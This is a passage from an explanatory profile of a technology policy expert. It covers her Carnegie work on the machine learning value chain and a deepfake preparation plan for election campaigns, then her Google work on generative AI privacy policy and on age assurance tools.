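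Nabi challenges Charlet's more basic assumption that defences against deliberate attacks are "exactly what is needed" for public health generally. Nabi argues that this was once reasonable, but that an adversary can now use AI to design a threat that defeats defences built for natural disease. On this view, a government that spends mostly on pandemics will neglect tracing attacks and watching for suspicious purchases. Charlet's plan included tracing, so the criticism applies less to her than to the 2022 American biodefence strategy, which Nabi says did not discuss it. Spending on public health still helps limit the damage from both natural and deliberate outbreaks.

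### The machine learning value chain

*What the Machine Learning Value Chain Means for Geopolitics* (Stanton, Lung and colleagues, August 2019) examined which countries would benefit from machine learning, the kind of AI in which computers learn from data instead of following explicit instructions for each decision. It divided the making of a product into five stages and looked for the countries strongest in each. Charlotte Stanton, who ran Carnegie's Silicon Valley office, was the first of the six authors and Charlet the last. The article does not show which of them contributed which ideas.

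Few countries publish figures on machine learning itself, so the authors used substitutes, or proxies:

| Stage | What happens | Proxy and leading places | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Devices record raw data | Mobile device users: China 1.22 billion, India 0.44 billion | No figure given |
| Data storage | Data centres hold the data | Largest data centres: United States 40% | 3 to 5% |
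| Data preparation | People clean and label the data | Science and engineering graduates: China 4.7 million, India 2.6 million | Not among the leaders named |
| Algorithm training | Computers learn to make predictions | Highly cited patent families: United States 28,031, Japan 6,221 | Not among the leaders named |
| Application development | Developers build a product to sell | Mobile app developers: Asia and the Pacific 33%, Europe 30%, North America 29% | Within the remaining 8% |

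Suppose a Brazilian company wants to sell an app that recognises crop diseases. Farmers photograph their plants, and a data centre in Brazil stores the pictures. Local workers label each one as healthy or diseased, which they can do without knowing English. To train a model on the pictures, the company needs data scientists and specialised chips, and in 2019 it would have had to buy the chips from American firms. Its developers then turn the model's predictions into an app. Brazil could take part in every stage, but some of the money spent on training would go abroad.

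The paper describes its proxies as useful but imperfect. Many science graduates never work with data, and the share who do may vary between countries. The proxy for less skilled work was the number of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Three quarters of them were in the United States, but this is only one marketplace. The figure for American data centres includes those that US companies own abroad, and it may be unclear who can benefit from the data held there. The choice of proxy can also change the ranking. China held the most machine learning patents but only 691 of the highly cited patent families.

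The authors then sorted countries into three groups:

- **Fast movers**, China and the United States, were investing heavily in most or all of the stages.
- **Moderate movers** were concentrating on particular stages. Germany, Japan and Taiwan invested in equipment, and Australia and South Korea in research and education.
- **Slow starters**, including most developing countries, had not yet invested significantly in any stage. Brazil was an exception because of its data centres, and Kenya because its high internet use allowed it to collect a lot of data.

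The authors attributed Brazil's success to cheap electricity, at $0.13 per kilowatt-hour, and suggested that other developing countries could follow. Their own figures make this doubtful. Electricity cost only $0.01 in Argentina, which was not among the leading locations, while Germany had about the same share of data centres as Brazil despite Western Europe's higher prices. The authors acknowledged that laws on where companies must store data also affect profits.

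They saw collecting and labelling data as the best immediate opportunities for countries that were slow to start in AI. Labelling did bring work to Kenya, but *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers labelling disturbing text for OpenAI earned less than $2 an hour. A country can start at this stage without gaining much. The paper had left open which stage creates the most value, and recommended research on it.

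The number of phone users in a country has proved a less reliable guide to how much data its companies can collect. Much of the training text for the large language models that have since become prominent came from the public internet, and companies could gather it without having many phone users at home.

The article's chip figures are old, but the pattern they show has lasted. American companies sold all the graphics processing units (GPUs) in 2017 and 2018. GPUs do many calculations at once, which makes them suitable for training AI models. US companies also sold 96 per cent of field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that users can reconfigure, in 2016. About 80 per cent of both types were made in Taiwan, South Korea and China in 2016. Taiwan made roughly 60 per cent of the world total, three times as much as the other two combined.

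American companies still lead in designing AI chips, and Taiwan leads in making the most advanced ones. US firms no longer have the GPU market to themselves, since Chinese companies such as Moore Threads also sell GPUs. Charlet and her co-authors had noticed that governments were beginning to treat some chips as strategic assets. The United States went much further in October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.

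The authors were most concerned about inequality. Over the previous 25 years, global manufacturing had increased inequality within countries but reduced it between them. They feared AI would increase both, because talent and wealth would collect in a few countries and cities.

### A plan for deepfakes

A deepfake is synthesized audio or video of a person saying or doing something they never said or did. In *Campaigns Must Prepare for Deepfakes*, Charlet and Citron (2019) expected manipulated or fabricated material about a major candidate to appear before the 2020 presidential election. Citron, then at Boston University, had testified to Congress about deepfakes that June.

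They took a cruder fake as a warning. In May 2019, an altered video made Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, appear drunk. It was fairly easy to recognise as a fake but got more than 2.5 million views on Facebook, according to BU Today's *LAW's Danielle Citron Warns That Deepfake Videos Could Undermine the 2020 Election*. Charlet and Citron were most worried about timing, since a fake released the night before an election could affect the result before anyone had corrected it. They advised every campaign to make eight preparations:

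1. Promise not to spread fake media about opponents knowingly, and ask supporters to do the same.
2. Learn the social media platforms' rules and how to report a fake.
3. Choose a response team, including legal, communications and policy staff.
4. Get a briefing from experts on current threats.
5. Run an exercise to find out how a fake could hurt the candidate.
6. Build relationships with platforms, fact-checkers and large news organisations.
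7. Arrange quick access to original recordings of the candidate.
8. Prepare web pages that staff can quickly adapt to answer a false claim.

Once a fake was out, the campaign should first assess how harmful it was and how fast it was spreading. A fake in which a candidate prefers Coke to Pepsi, for example, would not matter much. The campaign should then counter the fake with statements and genuine footage, while the platforms removed it or made it less visible. Finally, the campaign should repair the damage by contacting the groups of voters who still believed the fake, and share what it had learned.

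Most of this is ordinary crisis planning, which is a strength because it does not depend on how a particular fake works. However, the seventh preparation can expose an edited video but not a wholly invented scene, because there is no original recording to compare it with.

### How the deepfake forecasts turned out

Charlet and Citron wrote that it might be impossible to tell real videos from fake ones "soon (meaning months, not years)". Their timeline was too early for the 2020 election. As the pair had predicted, manipulated videos of candidates circulated, but most were crude edits, and no deepfake seriously disrupted the campaign.

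Later cases came closer to their scenario and used audio. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a recording appeared in which the leader of a major party seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Both said it was fake. His party lost, but there is no good evidence that the recording decided the result. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Contacts at social media companies, central to the 2019 plan, are less useful against phone calls.

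The first preparation they proposed has also met resistance. They believed that every candidate had more to lose than to gain from faked media, but at least one campaign seems to have judged otherwise. In June 2023, Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign shared a video with apparently AI-generated pictures of his rival Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the former government health adviser.

The article's claim about false news is also too strong. Charlet and Citron wrote that people are "ten times more likely" to spread fake news than accurate stories, and credited unnamed studies. In the best-known research on the question, published in *Science* in 2018, Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral studied about 126,000 stories on Twitter and found that false ones were 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted than true ones. The larger number may come from the same study's results on speed,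 such as the finding that false stories reached long chains of retweets nearly ten times faster than true stories reached shorter ones.

The correction doesn't change their practical advice. False stories did spread faster and further in that study, so a campaign would still need to respond quickly. The study also fits their point about emotion, because replies to false stories expressed more surprise and disgust.

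## What has she done and argued at Google?

### From Carnegie to Google

Charlet left Carnegie some time after September 2019, when the Encryption Working Group published its paper. She had probably stepped down as director by that December, because Michael Nelson ran the Technology and International Affairs Program from then on, according to a copy of his LinkedIn profile on Icebreaker Labs. Her biographies give no date for her move to Google, but she was there by April 2022, when a conference speaker list on Qwoted gave her title as director for data governance.

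In that job she dealt with privacy, information security and government access to data, according to American University's law school. She now leads Google's Privacy, Safety, and Security Center of Excellence, a global team of subject experts within the department that deals with governments for Google. Her IAPP biography also lists children's policy among her subjects. Google, unlike Carnegie, takes positions on public policy, and Charlet has presented them in her public writing since the move.

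She signed posts in 2024 and 2025 as global director of privacy, safety and security policy. IAPP's 2025 speaker list lists her as "Global Head", which is probably the same job. The latest dated evidence that she held it is from 10 November 2025, when she spoke at the annual conference of the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), so it is not certain that she was still in the post in late 2026.

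### The 2024 privacy paper

The main policy document connected with her at Google is *Generative AI and Privacy* (2024), a Google working paper on how privacy principles should apply to generative AI. Some press reports credit it to her, including CryptoSlate's *Google publishes new policy paper emphasizing privacy in AI development*. But the paper names no author, and "we" in it means Google.

Charlet did sign the 4 June 2024 blog post that presented the paper, which may explain the reports. In that post, *Designing for privacy in an AI world*, Charlet (2024) endorsed the paper's general approach and its emphasis on finished products. She did not repeat its most disputed recommendation, that governments should avoid using privacy law to restrict the processing of public data. That recommendation is Google's position, and her post does not show whether she agrees with it.

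Google applies six considerations to generative AI, mostly with examples from its own Gemini chatbot:

| Consideration | What developers should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Document their privacy practices and review products before launch | Engineers, product specialists or lawyers assess privacy risks |
| Transparency | Explain how they collect data and train models | Users see a privacy notice before they first use Gemini |
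| User controls | Let people manage their own data | Users can delete conversations or stop Gemini from saving them |
| Data minimisation | Use only the personal data that the purpose requires | Gemini deletes saved activity after 18 months by default |
| Output safeguards | Stop the product from revealing private or harmful material | A filter blocks questions about private individuals |
| Protections for minors | Explain the technology in suitable language and filter content | The product refers a user who asks about self-harm to sources of help |

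Some of these protections are fairly weak. Eighteen months is a long time to keep conversations by default, although users can shorten it to three. Google also tells Gemini users not to enter anything confidential, because human reviewers may see it. The warning is honest, but it leaves users to do some of the data minimisation themselves.

The output safeguards include measures against deepfakes, the subject of Charlet's 2019 plan for election campaigns. Google was using or exploring invisible watermarks, labels in a file's metadata, and a record of generated content for checking suspicious material. These tools could help a campaign identify a fake only if the company whose AI made it had used them.

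### Why Google wants rules to focus on outputs

The second of the paper's four recommendations is that privacy rules should focus more on the products people use than on how companies train the models behind them.

Suppose a nurse's name, employer and home town appear on a running club's results page and in a local newspaper, and an AI developer's software copies both pages. Under Google's approach, the developer may train a model on them because the purpose is to learn patterns in language, not to collect facts about the nurse. If someone later types the nurse's name into a chatbot and asks for the nurse's home address, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) checks whether the question is likely to contain a name and whether that name belongs to a public figure. The nurse is not a public figure, so the chatbot declines to answer. If the company has also approved the nurse's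 request to remove certain results, a second check suppresses them.

Google argues for concentrating on this later stage because leaks and false statements about people often happen when someone uses a product, and because the developer has more ways to prevent them then. Charlet called safeguards at this stage the most feasible approach and, in Google's view, the most effective one.

Removing personal data before training is difficult. A model trained without names cannot learn to write about historical events, and software often cannot tell a name from an ordinary word or a living person from a dead one. Google once considered filtering out a type of identification number, but found that its format matched the coordinates used to describe a box, so the filter would also have deleted useful geometry. Google accepts that it makes sense to filter out some material, such as identity documents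 and payment card details.

The output filter may also fail if the nurse has the same name as a famous footballer, or if the question describes the nurse without using a name. The filter is part of the chatbot, not the model, so anyone who downloads one of Google's publicly available Gemma models can run it without the filter.

The two stages are also less separate than the recommendation suggests. Google says it may use Gemini conversations and feedback to train the model further, so what a user types can become training data. Rules that covered only outputs would not apply to that training.

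### Does a trained model contain personal data?

Charlet wrote that models "are not 'databases'" and that their purpose is not to identify individuals. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that represent patterns in the data, so there is no entry for a particular person that an engineer could look up and delete.

But models can memorise some of their training text. In November 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, several of them at Google, reported that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat one word for ever, it eventually began to produce passages from its training data, including a real person's contact details. Google recommends deleting duplicate text before training to reduce memorisation.

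Data protection authorities have disagreed about what this means in law. In July 2024 Hamburg's authority took a view close to Google's, arguing that a language model holds fragments of words and the relationships between them, so storing the model is not processing personal data. It did not think that extracting a memorised passage changed this. In its view, people would still have rights over what a chatbot built on the model produces.

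The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a stricter view in December 2024, concluding that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The developer has to show that someone using reasonably likely means would have only an insignificant chance of extracting personal data from the model or identifying people from it. Regulators decide this case by case. The Board also warned that unlawful training could make later use of the model unlawful, so a good output filter does not by itself ensure that the use is lawful.

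The disagreement affects what the nurse can demand. If the model contains personal data, the nurse may have a right to have it erased, and suppressing an answer may not be enough. Google says that removing the influence of particular examples from a trained model is an unsolved research problem, and that retraining without them is extremely expensive. These difficulties are real, and they support the case for checking the data before training starts.

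### The dispute over public data

Google's third recommendation is to protect access to publicly available data, some of which is about people. Google argues that this data makes models more accurate, and Charlet added that it can reduce bias, for example by teaching a model to understand names from different cultures.

Regulators had already objected to the idea that anyone may freely use public data. In August 2023, twelve data protection authorities, including those of Britain and Canada, warned that privacy law in most countries still covers personal information that anyone can see online. The Dutch authority went further in May 2024, concluding that scraping, the automatic copying of web pages, is almost always illegal when companies or private individuals use it to collect personal data. Someone who puts their name on a running club's website has not necessarily agreed to let a company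 use it in a commercial AI product.

Google answers partly by arguing that criminals and hostile intelligence services will train on public data whatever the law says, so restrictions could leave them with more powerful models than law-abiding companies have. The argument is stronger for states than for criminals, few of whom could afford to train a leading model from scratch. It also depends on how much a restriction would weaken the companies' models. A duty to skip certain websites or honour objections would probably weaken them far less than a ban on scraping.

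Google has a commercial interest here because it trains its models mainly on public information, and tighter rules could raise its costs or expose it to legal claims. Its technical points may still be right, but policymakers have reason to want independent evidence of how much quality a model loses when its developer removes personal data, which the paper does not measure.

European law has so far let companies train AI on public data under certain conditions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has no general exemption for public data, so a company that trains on such data needs a legal basis. Developers usually rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to show that they need the data and that people's rights do not outweigh their purpose. The European Data Protection Board accepted that AI training can pass this test. In May 2025 a court in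 Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on the public posts of its adult users, and in November the European Commission proposed writing into the GDPR that AI developers may rely on legitimate interests. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

These decisions moved towards Google's position on public data, but not towards its view that training should be left largely alone. In September 2024, three months after the paper came out, Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into whether Google had met any duty it had to assess privacy risks before using Europeans' data to develop PaLM 2, an earlier language model.

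The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and California's privacy law excludes much publicly available information. Google's *Generative AI and Privacy policy recommendations*, a web page that links to company news from 2026, calls for a single federal law to replace the differing state rules. Google relies on public data for training, but says it does not take data from private databases or pages that require a login unless the site's owner allows it.

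### The other recommendations and the move to AI agents

The first and fourth recommendations are less disputed. Google wants regulators to weigh the benefits of AI against its privacy risks, coordinate across countries, and set up "sandboxes" where companies test new products under supervision. It also wants more research on using AI to protect privacy. One idea is to treat a company's use of privacy-enhancing technologies, such as federated learning, as a reason for a lower fine. Federated learning trains a model across many people's devices without collecting their raw data in one place.

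The fourth recommendation also covers AI tools for cyber defence, a subject closer to Charlet's earlier career. Such tools could detect when an employee has access to more of a network than the job requires, or stop someone from copying personal data out of it.

By 2026 Google's privacy argument had shifted to AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. In *Evolving expectations of what's possible* (2026), Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, described a feature that connects Google Search to a person's Gmail and photographs. He said users should be able to switch such connections on and off, but that notices and consent forms "can't be the whole solution". This strengthens the case for the 2024 emphasis on products, because an agent reads private messages when someone uses it, whatever its developer left out of the training data. A mistake during use is also more serious when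 it involves private messages than when it involves a public web page.

### Age checks

Charlet's other substantial signed piece at Google is about age assurance, which means estimating or confirming a user's age. In *An age assurance tool for Europe and beyond*, Charlet (2025) supported the European Commission's plan to let companies choose methods according to the risk, and promoted Credential Manager, a Google tool for Android phones.

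The tool uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. A bank or government issues a digital credential that includes the user's date of birth. When a website asks whether the user is over 18, the phone produces a proof that they are. The website can check this proof without learning the user's name or birthday. In July 2025 Google announced a partnership with Sparkasse, a German savings bank network, to let customers prove their age this way.

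Charlet opposed a rival plan, backed by Meta, under which app stores would check ages for every app. She made three objections:

- It would not cover desktop computers or other devices that families share.
- It might not work for apps already installed on a phone, as Meta's often are.
- It would send children's age ranges to millions of developers who do not need them.

The third is the most serious, and it applies the principle of data minimisation more strictly than Google does to training data. But Google runs the main app store for Android, so Meta's plan would give Google much of the work and legal responsibility. That gives Google a reason to oppose the plan and Meta a reason to support it. Charlet was also following an established company line. In March, Ghanem (2025) had raised the same concern about developers in *Google's legislative proposal for keeping kids safe online*.

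Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, was "furious" about Meta's advertising for its plan, according to PPC Land's *Google executive criticizes Meta's age verification approach as risky for children*. She complained that Meta should have spent the money on building an age check, which is not an endorsement of Google's alternative.

In June 2025, Google's method could prove only that someone was over 18, and Charlet acknowledged that age ranges for younger users would need further standards and protections. People without a suitable credential also need another way to prove their age.

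### Conference appearances and wider AI risks

Charlet has spoken regularly at privacy conferences, but published accounts include little of what she said. IAPP lists only the titles of a 2022 session on codes of conduct, a 2024 session on accountable AI, and two 2025 sessions, one on technology in a new political era and the other on geopolitics and "tech sovereignty".

Valentino (2025), in *FPF Experts Take The Stage at the 2025 IAPP Global Privacy Summit*, briefly describes the April 2025 session on the new political era, held with speakers from Palantir and the software trade group BSA. Valentino reports that the panellists agreed companies must still deal with privacy to keep customers' trust, whoever is in government. They also discussed model transparency and making systems and rules work together, but Valentino does not attribute any of these points to Charlet. At the November 2025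 conference, Charlet had a 15-minute session on age checks, which FOSI describes as covering the challenges and opportunities of methods that protect privacy.

Neither of her signed posts on AI privacy and age checks discusses catastrophic risk from AI, or alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In the 2024 post she mentions that AI could worsen existing social problems and create new ones, but the specific dangers she discusses concern personal data. Google's paper comes a little closer to these topics when it warns that hostile groups could build more powerful models than companies that follow the rules. That warning concerns who controls AI, and the paper does not consider whether people could lose control of it.
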